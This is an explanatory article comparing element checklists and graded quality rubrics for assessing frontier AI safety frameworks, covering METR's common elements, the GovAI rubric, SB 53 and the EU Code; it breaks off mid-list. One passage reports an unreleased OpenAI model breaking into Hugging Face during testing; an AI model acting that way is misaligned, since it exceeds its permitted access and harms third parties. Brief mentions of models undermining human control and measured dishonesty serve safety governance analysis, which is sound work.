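# Element Checklists and Graded Quality Rubrics for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

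## What safety frameworks are and why outsiders assess them

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it will identify severe risks from those models, measure them and keep them within limits it considers acceptable. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and loss of human control over the models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

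Outside researchers, campaign groups and, increasingly, governments assess these frameworks. Some use an element checklist, which records whether a framework contains each item on a list, such as a condition for halting deployment. Others use a graded rubric, which grades the quality of each aspect of a framework on a scale and describes what each grade means. The same framework can score well under one method and badly under the other.

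### One threat, followed to a decision

The cybersecurity entry in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the parts fit together. The threat is that someone acting alone could use a very capable model to break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for this threat, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards. A model crosses the upper threshold, called Critical, if it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on previously unknown flaws) in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also crosses if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

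OpenAI runs capability evaluations during development and before deployment to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. A model at the lower threshold, High, may be released to the public only with safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI must have security controls in place while developing it. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it had not yet determined what safeguards would be adequate for the Critical level. The framework instead has a halting condition, a stated circumstance in which the developer will stop deploying or developing a model. OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and controls that meet a Critical standard.

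The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, studies the evidence and recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

### The four usual components

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), a paper from the research institute GovAI, sorts the contents of a typical framework into four components. General risk-management standards such as ISO 31000 share these components. Risk identification covers the threats that worry the developer and the point at which each would become unacceptable. In risk assessment, the developer gathers evidence about what a model can do, mostly through evaluations, and states which results would show a dangerous ability. Risk mitigation matches safeguards to levels of risk and includes the "red lines" past which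 the developer must pause. Risk governance covers who monitors the company's compliance, who oversees its decisions, and what outsiders are told. In OpenAI's framework, the halting condition is part of mitigation and the Safety Advisory Group is part of governance.

Real documents fit this scheme loosely. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for one assessment before safeguards and another after, followed by a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse risks, that decision may take rival products into account, because Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a similar model with few safeguards is already public. The governance part of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is unusually specific about who can approve a model for deployment, naming two officers, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk.

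Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) departs furthest from the pattern. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it promises a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must argue its case. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. OpenAI comes close to setting a fixed test and a fixed safeguard for every threshold, while Anthropic's policy has much less of this.

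Developers also define the most serious harms differently. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The GovAI paper sets the threshold for catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which it describes as somewhat arbitrary. Anthropic gives no number and relies on the plain meaning of "catastrophic risk".

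### From September 2023 to late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September that year. OpenAI followed with a beta version in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, in July 2024. More companies published frameworks after a summit in Seoul where sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. The eight newer ones came from Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

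Several of those texts were soon revised or replaced. Anthropic released version 3.0 in February 2026, revised it four times by July, and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Meta replaced and renamed its framework on 8 April, the date of its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Google DeepMind updated its framework nine days later, and xAI's new document took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026).

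OpenAI is the exception among the five, though that may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite on 18 August. One of its unreleased models had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, was close to the Critical cyber threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still rated the model under the Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 update.

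| Developer | Version listed by METR, December 2025 | Version in force in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Version 2, of 15 April 2025; rewrite announced 18 August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, of 8 April 2026 |
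| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, effective 30 June 2026 |

A score applies only to the version assessed, because revisions can change the commitments themselves. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since version 3.0, its framework has separated the plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development.

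Meta's changes are smaller. One makes the framework stricter, and the other weakens its wording on stopping development. Meta previously tied its thresholds to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. It now uses "substantially contribute" to one, a lower bar that should cover more models. Meta also previously said that it would "stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk. The corresponding sentence in the new version omits those words and refers the reader to a table of measures.

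Frameworks began as voluntary statements, but California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that the law has already inspired similar legal frameworks in New York and Illinois. Some companies have responded by writing a second document. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices line up with Californian and European rules. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and, OpenAI notes, includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Assessors now have to decide which document to read, since the voluntary and legal ones may contain different promises.

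### Why outsiders assess them

The most obvious reason for outsiders to assess a safety framework is to find its faults. Nobody has long experience of containing severe risks from AI, so first attempts will have holes, and the company that wrote a policy is badly placed to see them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the update overall but points out that the framework's new governance section doesn't indicate who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The framework also adds a threshold for models that might undermine human control, but the reviewer could not tell from the wording which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. Google can fix both defects by adding a few paragraphs, if it has settled the answers internally.

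Assessment may also put reputational pressure on companies. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* expresses the hope that firms that want to look responsible will improve their frameworks after a poor grade, which could lead to a race to the top. This depends on the grades being public and on people regarding the graders as legitimate. There is little evidence that it works. Developers do read one another's frameworks. OpenAI credits Meta's with informing its criteria for which risks to track, and notes that its own internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. But developers could borrow from one another in this way without any graders.

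The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has outside experts grade AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks but that these "have weak teeth". It also linked the updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. If the deadlines prompted the updates, concern for reputation explains less of the change.

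Regulators are a third audience. The 2024 GovAI paper argued for preparing them because law might one day require frameworks, and officials would then need practice in judging them. California law now does require them. The paper also observes that the skill officials need depends on the type of law. Checking a framework against a rule that prescribes its contents is much easier than judging whether it would achieve a goal set by law, such as keeping risk acceptable. California's law, SB 53, asks developers to describe how they approach a list of topics, including their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and then to comply with what they wrote. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the general approach "trust but verify," in which companies design the practices and disclose their evidence, and public bodies test the claims.

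Finally, most people cannot evaluate these documents for themselves. The documents are technical, and a company has an interest in presenting its own as stronger than it is, which the GovAI paper calls "safety washing". Even a neutral catalogue can mislead readers who take inclusion for approval. METR warns at the top of its index of published policies that listing a document does not endorse its substance, and says it hopes the index will enable "more dialogue, comparison, and critique".

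### Presence, quality and adherence

Take the halting condition again. Does the document state one? Is it a good one? Will the company keep to it? Presence, quality and adherence are separate matters, and evidence that settles one may leave the other two wide open. Here are two invented sentences that a developer might write:

> "If a model shows dangerous capabilities, we may pause its deployment as appropriate."

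> "If a model completes our network-intrusion test before an outside auditor has approved its safeguards, the chief safety officer will withdraw it from all users within 24 hours, and only the board may restore it."

Both contain a halting condition, so an assessor who looks only for the element will mark it present twice. (A stricter presence test, the rule that decides which passages count, could throw out the vague sentence because of its "may".)

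The two sentences differ greatly in quality. The vague one omits which capabilities are dangerous, who decides, how quickly, and what would end the pause. Its "may" and "as appropriate" are discretionary language, wording that leaves the developer free not to act. The specific sentence includes all of these details, but it could still be a bad rule. The intrusion test might be so hard that a dangerous model fails it, or the auditor might depend on the company for income. A grader would need to know something about security and auditing to notice these problems.

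Outsiders can't predict from either sentence what the company will do, but they can check afterwards whether it kept the specific commitment. If the company left the model online for a week, anyone with the dates could show that it had broken it. The vague commitment is hard to break because "may" also allows the company to do nothing.

Published frameworks mix discretionary language with firmer commitments. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if running it would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk. In the same document, it commits more firmly to proceeding with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, though xAI itself decides whether they are.

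OpenAI's halting condition faced a real test in August 2026, and the case shows how hard it is to judge whether a company has followed its framework, even when the text looks clear. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It introduced stricter security controls, paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them, and began monitoring all the model's agentic work, so that "further development of this model happens safely and securely". On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating.

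OpenAI's April 2025 framework does not settle whether the company met its requirement to halt further development, because OpenAI left the Critical standard to be specified later. On one reading, the requirement did not yet apply in August, because "cannot rule out" is short of "reached". On another, the new controls were the missing standard, and the duty to halt lapsed once OpenAI had written them down. A less generous reader would object that the company wrote the standard under pressure, judged for itself which activities met it, and never stopped the rest. Leaving the standard unspecified was a flaw in the framework's quality, and a careful grader could have found it a year earlier. But an outsider would need access to the company to learn whether the controls were adequate and what work continued behind them.

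Some developers have begun to offer a little of that access. Anthropic has committed to having a third party review, about once a year, whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewers will not assess substantive outcomes, so Anthropic could pass even if the policy itself were too weak.

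## Element checklists: testing whether a commitment is present

The main example of an element checklist is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which has been through several editions.

METR based its checklist on existing frameworks rather than on a theory of what a framework needs. In August 2024, it compared three detailed frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and described what they had in common (METR, 2024). In March 2025, it looked for the same nine elements in nine more frameworks, and in December 2025 it repeated the exercise with newer versions of some documents. The checklist therefore measures how closely a framework resembles three early ones. It could not include anything that only one of those companies did, or that none of them did. For instance, it has no element for how much risk a developer will accept, and METR remarks that nobody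 agrees on what an acceptable level would be.

The table gives METR's definitions in shortened form, with the number of frameworks, out of twelve, in which it found each element.

| Element | What METR looks for | March 2025 | December 2025 | Frameworks without it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
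| Model weight security | Measures to keep unauthorised people from getting the model's weights | 11 | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access, or on the model itself, that prevent misuse | 11 | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment to stop deploying if dangerous abilities arrive before safeguards do | 8 | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | The same commitment for further development | 7 | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
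| Capability elicitation | An intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Evaluation frequency | Concrete timelines for when and how often to test | 9 | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | An intention to set up internal and external oversight | 10 | 12 | None |
| Updating | An intention to revise the framework periodically | 12 | 12 | None |

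Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR points out that deployment mitigations work only while the developer alone holds the weights. This is also why it lists separate conditions for halting deployment and halting development. Keeping a model off the market protects the public from its misuse, but a model that thieves can copy is dangerous even before it is deployed. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look harmless in tests, so capability elicitation involves removing the refusals, supplying tools and improving the prompts before measuring what the model can do.

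METR describes frameworks but does not score them, whereas the watchdog group The Midas Project scores them in its tracker. METR calls its analysis "descriptive, not prescriptive" and warns that a gap does not necessarily mean a company is breaking a rule. METR may have missed a passage, or the company may cover the matter in another document. METR also disclaims any endorsement in its index of published policies.

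Companies can still use a description as a template. In its framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA promises to restrict access to the weights of any frontier model and cites METR's 2024 list in a footnote to that sentence. METR then quotes the same sentence as evidence that NVIDIA's framework contains the element. METR (2025) has also written an example framework based partly on the common elements, though it says the example is not necessarily its ideal.

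The table is also becoming outdated. In November 2026, METR's page still showed the December 2025 results, which predate the 2026 revisions by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### The Seoul commitments

Unlike METR's list, which records what companies already wrote, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists what their frameworks should do. Britain and South Korea announced it on 21 May 2024 with sixteen signatories, and four more companies joined later. The copy in the policy database AGORA has eight numbered paragraphs, each of which mixes items that a reader can tick with wording that calls for judgement.

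| Paragraph | A reader can tick | A reader has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assessing risk | The company assesses risks before deployment | When testing during training, or by outsiders, is "appropriate" |
| II. Thresholds | It sets out thresholds, explains how it chose them and gives examples of intolerable situations | What would count as "adequately mitigated"; whether the thresholds fit international agreements |
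| III. Mitigations | It describes safety and security measures | Whether the security controls are "robust" |
| IV. Crossing a threshold | It has a process for this, and commits not to develop or deploy if mitigations cannot keep risk below the threshold | Whether its method could tell that the remaining risk is low enough |
| V. Improvement | It has a process for monitoring its mitigations | Whether it "continually" invests in doing better |
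| VI. Governance | It assigns roles and responsibilities | Whether it gives them "sufficient resources" |
| VII. Transparency | It publishes information on how it is carrying out the commitments | Whether the harm from publishing the rest would be "disproportionate" to the benefit |
| VIII. Outsiders | It explains how outsiders take part | Very little, since the company need only explain how they take part "if at all" |

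The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in these paragraphs. A company that never consulted its government about thresholds could reply that consultation was not appropriate, and an assessor could not mark it down without first deciding when it is appropriate. Paragraphs V and VI are difficult for a different reason, which is that an assessor cannot tell from the framework whether the company adheres to its commitments to invest continually and pay for enough staff.

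Paragraph IV is the firmest of the eight, and a presence check is enough to show that some companies' frameworks fall short of it. The paragraph covers development as well as deployment, but METR found no condition for halting development in the frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Naver or xAI, four of the original sixteen signatories.

The signatories also promised to publish a framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had already done so. Meta published its framework on 3 February and Microsoft on 8 February, according to the Longterm Wiki's copy of METR's index. By March, METR had counted all twelve, though xAI's was still marked as a draft.

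Six signatories had published nothing when METR updated its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. An early 2025 copy of the index has the same six names, so none of them had published anything in the meantime. Two others are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR leaves both out of its count of twelve frameworks. A more lenient assessor might have counted fourteen from the twenty signatories, so even whether a company has published a framework depends on a presence test.

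### Lists in law

California's SB 53 puts a list of this kind into law. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and developers of such models must publish a framework if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

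*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" matters including industry standards, thresholds for catastrophic risk, mitigations, third-party assessment, the security of unreleased weights and internal governance. The word "approaches" makes this close to a pure presence test. For example, a developer must describe its approach to third-party assessment, but this part of the law sets no minimum for how often outsiders test a model or what they examine. Thresholds "may include" several tiers, so a single tier is enough.

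METR prints the matching passages of SB 53 beside its nine elements, but quotes none for capability elicitation or halting development. For halting deployment, the closest passage it finds requires developers to describe how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy. On a literal reading, a developer could cover these topics without stating any halting condition. This fits the bill's aims. Before it passed, an analysis for the California State Assembly described it as taking "a light-touch approach that focuses on transparency".

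Other parts of SB 53 are more exact. A developer must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law also defines catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar for severe harm, so an official can see that the framework alone might leave out incidents that the law covers.

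The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also sets quality conditions for the elements on its list. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the measures that METR quotes, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. If a developer wrote that it treats a model as high-risk whenever its experts consider it dangerous, that might meet California's requirement, because it describes an approach to thresholds. It would probably not meet the Code's, because an outsider could not measure whether a model had reached the tier.

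Signatories also commit to proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, to make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. When they update a framework, they must add a version number, a date and a log of changes. Anyone can check whether the log exists, but an assessor must know how to attack a model to judge whether a safeguard is robust enough, and making that judgment means grading quality.

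The final Code dates from July 2025. The AI Act, as passed, allows the European Commission to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. Developers may not yet meet conditions like "measurable". In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that the newly updated frameworks of five leading developers, including xAI and Meta, sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. A threshold without a number can still be measurable if it has some other observable test.

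### What counts as present

METR gives definitions and quotes the passages behind its marks, but it doesn't say how firm or specific a passage must be to show that a commitment is present. Readers have to infer this from its decisions, and METR could have decided several of them differently.

A checklist can mark an element as present when the work needed to apply it is only promised. The coding start-up Magic sets out capability levels for four threats but calls them illustrative, and commits to developing detailed evaluations before it deploys frontier coding models. METR marks capability thresholds as present, which fits the definition because Magic does name levels of ability. One is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. But until the evaluations exist, Magic has no agreed way to find out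 whether a model has reached that level.

Magic's promise deserves credit because it is tied to an event. If a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of coding ability, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations before substantial further development. If the evaluations are not ready, it will halt development until they are. A company that wrote only "we will develop evaluations" could delay the work indefinitely and still get credit for the commitment. A sensible presence test would credit a promise only if the company names a date or event by which it must deliver.

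A second problem is that METR's definitions set different standards for different elements. For the two halting conditions METR looks for commitments, while for capability elicitation, accountability and updating it looks only for "intentions". Two of these three easier elements are present in all twelve frameworks, but readers learn little from that result because a company can state an intention in one sentence. METR counts updating as present in both Anthropic's version 2.2 and xAI's framework. Under Anthropic's, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, the board approved them, and the company recorded them in a change log. xAI wrote that "we intend to publish updates".

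METR's introduction defines updating more strictly, as an intention to revise the framework "with protocols detailing how this will be done". Under that definition, at least five of the twelve marks would look doubtful. The passages METR quotes from Naver, Meta, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA promise or expect updates but set out no procedure for making them, though the companies may describe one elsewhere in their documents. Accountability has the same problem, because METR's definition covers "both internal and external oversight" but the passages it quotes for Naver and NVIDIA describe only internal teams and boards.

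NVIDIA's entry in the table is odd because METR lists the company for halting development but not for capability thresholds, which leaves open what would trigger a halt. METR quotes the phrase "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". NVIDIA sorts its models into five levels of risk, but these depend on the intended use, the breadth of the model's abilities and how autonomously it acts. A model that detects surgical instruments ranks above one that counts stock because it is used in a hospital. Simkin and colleagues place every frontier model in the top level, where an independent committee such as NVIDIA's ethics committee must approve a detailed risk assessment.

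That is a real control, but the level stays the same whether or not a frontier model can help to build a weapon, so it doesn't establish when a pause becomes necessary. METR was right to leave capability thresholds unmarked. The halting mark is much harder to defend, because METR's definition requires a commitment to stop if capabilities of concern emerge before adequate mitigations are in place. NVIDIA also writes that it can consider withdrawing a model from the market as a last resort, but METR gives it no mark for halting deployment. This makes little practical difference for now, because NVIDIA stated in the same document that it had no frontier models in development.

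Google DeepMind's mark for halting development also rests on a generous reading. METR quotes a passage on when Google will consider a model's risk acceptable "for further development or deployment". A reader can infer that development should stop when the conditions are not met, but the passage contains no promise to stop, and it introduces the conditions with "for example". Magic gets no mark for halting deployment, although it requires mitigations before wide release if its evaluations reveal a serious threat. Naver gets one for writing that it should deploy only systems whose safeguards have proved effective, which is hard to distinguish from Magic's commitment.

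A checklist can hide differences in what commitments cover, as well as in how firm they are. xAI's best-known thresholds are an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK. These are numerical, but they measure how often the model refuses or lies, whereas a capability threshold concerns what the model is able to do. METR found that Cohere uses blocklists, safety classifiers and human review as deployment mitigations, but notes that its framework concentrates on risks to business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs. Filters for those problems may not stop a model from assisting with a biological weapon.

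METR credits eight companies with a condition for halting development. If a passage had to name a trigger and commit the company to stopping, six would still qualify on the passages METR quotes: Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA would not. Microsoft would only just qualify, because its trigger is a risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", and Microsoft decides when that is so. A still stricter test might require that outsiders be able to recognise the trigger, which would exclude more companies but also bring the assessor close to grading.

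### The case for checklists

An assessor can apply a checklist using the published documents and a set of definitions, without access to the company or training in biosecurity. METR found nothing in Naver's framework on protecting model weights, and noticing that omission takes no security expertise. Considerable expertise is needed, however, to judge xAI's claim that its protections would stop a motivated thief who lacks the backing of a state.

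Checklists are also fairly easy to repeat. METR asked the same nine questions in March and December 2025 and printed the passages behind its answers, so readers can check the evidence for any mark they disagree with. Between the two editions, frameworks gained six marks and lost one. Some of this reflects real revision, since xAI replaced its draft with a finished document. But Cohere gained a mark for deployment mitigations and Meta gained one for evaluation frequency, even though the December edition still quoted each company describing its framework as a first version. Those two changes probably came from METR reading the same text differently. A written test for whether a commitment is present, with a few examples of passages that fail, would reduce this inconsistency with almost no effort.

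The best argument for the method is that it exposes gaps. Four companies signed a commitment that covers halting development, then published frameworks in which METR found no condition for doing so. Six signatories had no framework at all. These findings are serious, and a company cannot easily dismiss them as a matter of taste. The remedies are also obvious, since a company can add the missing condition or publish a framework.

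METR's leniency makes its findings of absence more reliable. If an assessor accepts even a vague phrase and still finds nothing, the element is very likely missing from the document. A mark for presence is weaker evidence, because the assessor may have found only a vague phrase. Under a strict test, a mark for presence is stronger evidence, but a missing mark may only show that the company wrote loosely. An assessor who wants to publish a list of gaps should therefore read generously and, before publishing, ask each company to point to any passage or separate document that fills them.

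## Graded rubrics: judging how well a framework is built

A graded rubric divides quality into separate questions, or criteria. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, the GovAI paper by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, has seven criteria in three categories. Each criterion has a few indicators, 21 in all, which are narrower questions that help the grader choose a grade.

| Category | Criterion | What the grader judges | Indicators |
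|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | How likely the framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it | Causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | How well it copes with unforeseen risks and with tests or safeguards that fail | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Whether the company can realistically do what it promises | Difficulty of the commitments; the developer's competence; resources committed |
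| Adherence | Compliance | How likely the staff are to carry out the commitments | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Whether those staff have the means and independence to do so | Access to resources; autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the commitments well enough to grade them | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
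| Assurance | External scrutiny | Whether the company commits to regular checks by third parties | Expert review; implementation audits |

Effectiveness measures whether the plan would work if the company followed it. Adherence measures how likely the company is to follow it, which graders judge from signs such as clear responsibilities and penalties for non-compliance. An adherence grade is a forecast, so a good one does not prove that the company has followed the plan. Assurance measures how much outsiders can find out about both effectiveness and adherence.

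A high grade on the indicators requires much more than the stated intentions that satisfy parts of METR's checklist. Under the "revisions" indicator, a grader would look for continual review based on new research. Ideally, the company would also state the conditions under which its framework is valid and the points at which it must update the framework before going further. xAI's stated intention to publish updates would score very low, while Magic's promise to have its evaluations ready before it continues development comes much closer to this ideal.

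Some of the criteria conflict. A company that promised to train no frontier model until it had a formal proof of safety might do very well on credibility and very badly on feasibility, because nobody knows how to produce such a proof. Robustness also has downsides, and graders are supposed to consider whether an extra margin of safety justifies them. The paper therefore recommends grading each criterion separately. A single letter grade for the whole framework would hide these trade-offs, while grading all 21 indicators would often take too long.

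There are six grades, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The grade depends on how far the framework satisfies the criterion, from fully to not at all; how much room for improvement is left, from marginal changes to almost every part; and whether the effort matches the stakes of a catastrophe. A framework that does well on one of these will usually do well on the others, but a company could work very hard on a threat it has misunderstood. The grader would then have to decide how much credit the effort deserves.

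### Grading one passage for credibility

Suppose a developer's framework contains this invented passage:

> "We treat a model as high-risk for biology if it scores above 80% on our internal set of multiple-choice virology questions. We will release a high-risk model only with a filter that blocks dangerous requests."

A checklist would mark a capability threshold as present, even under a strict test, because the passage has a number, a trigger and the word "will". A grader judging credibility would ask whether the developer has good reason to think the arrangement would work.

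The grader first assesses causal pathways, the explanation of how the threshold, test and safeguard would together keep risk acceptable. The developer leaves most of this explanation to the reader. Presumably, a model that answers virology questions well could help someone make a weapon, and the filter would prevent this. But the developer does not explain why the danger begins at 80%, why answering questions well indicates an ability to help in a laboratory, or why the filter would stop a determined user.

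The passage also contains no empirical evidence. The rubric is somewhat lenient about this because safety frameworks are so new that peer-reviewed studies often won't exist, but a developer could still run its own tests and describe them.

The developer cites no expert opinion, so the grader would have to consult experts. A virologist might well object that multiple-choice questions test textbook knowledge, when much of the difficulty of making a weapon lies in practical laboratory skill.

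D seems a fair grade. The passage deserves better than an F because it names a real threat, a test and a relevant safeguard. Almost all the reasoning that would connect them is missing. Now suppose the developer adds this:

> "People who try to grow a dangerous virus mostly fail at the laboratory work. We therefore asked 200 volunteers with basic training to attempt harmless versions of that work, each using one of four models or none. Volunteers whose model scored above 80% on our questions succeeded twice as often as those without a model. Weaker models made no measurable difference. Specialists then spent 400 hours attacking our filter, and none extracted a usable protocol. Six outside biosecurity experts reviewed both studies. Five judged the threshold and the filter adequate, and we publish the sixth's objections."

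The threshold and the filter are the same as before, but the grade rises to about a B. Explaining the reasoning might have been enough for a C, and the two studies raise the grade further. The expert review helps less because experts can share a bias, so the rubric gives their opinion less weight than experiments. Five endorsements without the studies would not have earned a B.

The passage still falls short of an A. Nobody has repeated the experiment, harmless tasks may be easier than the real ones, and a filter doesn't help once someone has stolen the model's weights. A stricter grader could give it a C for that last gap alone. If the developer also applied the filter to models scoring above 70%, to allow for error in the test, that would count under robustness instead. And since the rubric grades whole frameworks, a good passage on biology would only partly support a good credibility grade.

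Few real frameworks could include the second passage honestly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models assessed. These trials measure how much a model helps people cause harm. The index's evidence does include preliminary laboratory results for Google DeepMind, which ran such work because of doubts that written tests predict real-world risk well. A low credibility grade may therefore partly reflect the immaturity of the science.

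### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* suggests three ways of collecting grades.

| Method | How it works | Cost | What graders can see | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade each criterion on a form and may give reasons | Lowest | Public documents | A rigid form can miss context |
| Delphi study | Experts fill in the survey, read a summary of one another's anonymous reasons, discuss them in a workshop and may then change their grades | Higher, because of the workshops and coordination | Public documents and the other experts' reasons | Low response rates; participants may defer to prominent colleagues |
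| Audit | Auditors interview staff, read confidential files and may watch safety tests before grading | Highest | Public and confidential material | The company has to cooperate and not interfere |

Audits have the greatest advantage in grading credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment. An outsider can read that a company has a safety team but can hardly tell whether the product team regularly overrules it, which an auditor might learn by interviewing both teams.

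The drawback of audits is that the auditors would probably have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and in the paper's version the company may choose and commission them. If the company also controls what they publish, an audit may help its managers without adding to the public pressure that grades are supposed to create. It would be sensible to survey outside experts on transparency and external scrutiny, which they can judge from the text, and to spend the audit budget on compliance and empowerment. Companies would have to agree beforehand to let the auditors publish their grades.

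### Six limitations and no published grades

The paper lists six weaknesses of the rubric. The most practical is that the rubric contains no sample commitments, so a company with a poor grade does not learn what to write instead. For example, a developer with a D for robustness learns that it needs something like safety margins, but not how large they should be.

Three more limitations come from the rubric's dependence on judgement. Criteria such as robustness and feasibility are hard to measure objectively, so graders may disagree. Few people have the expertise to grade frameworks credibly. Graders may also struggle to distinguish six levels, especially middle ones such as C and D. The paper defends some of this subjectivity because nobody can yet specify exactly what a good framework contains. That defence is reasonable for the credibility criterion but less convincing for external scrutiny,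 where a grader could check how often audits take place and who carries them out.

The remaining two limitations are that the seven criteria probably leave out something important and that they aren't weighted. A framework with an A on five criteria and an F on both credibility and robustness would be useless, but a reader who averaged the grades would think it decent.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also object that high-level criteria leave open which practices would satisfy them, and use 65 narrower ones instead. They expect a framework that scores well on their criteria to do well on the GovAI rubric too. This can't be tested yet, because nobody had applied the rubric to real frameworks when they wrote in December 2025, and nobody appears to have published a full set of grades since.

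The work involved may be one reason. A survey on twelve frameworks would require 84 grades from each participant. With more than 20 participants, the paper's preferred size, the total would be over 1,680 grades, ideally with reasons for each. The rubric's design is carefully argued, but how well it works in practice is still unknown.

### Titus's nine criteria

An earlier proposal came from Titus, whose nine criteria appeared in the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* in 2024. The article was a response to a request for comments from NIST, the US standards agency. Under these criteria, a framework should:

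- cover the full range of catastrophic risks, including unknown ones;
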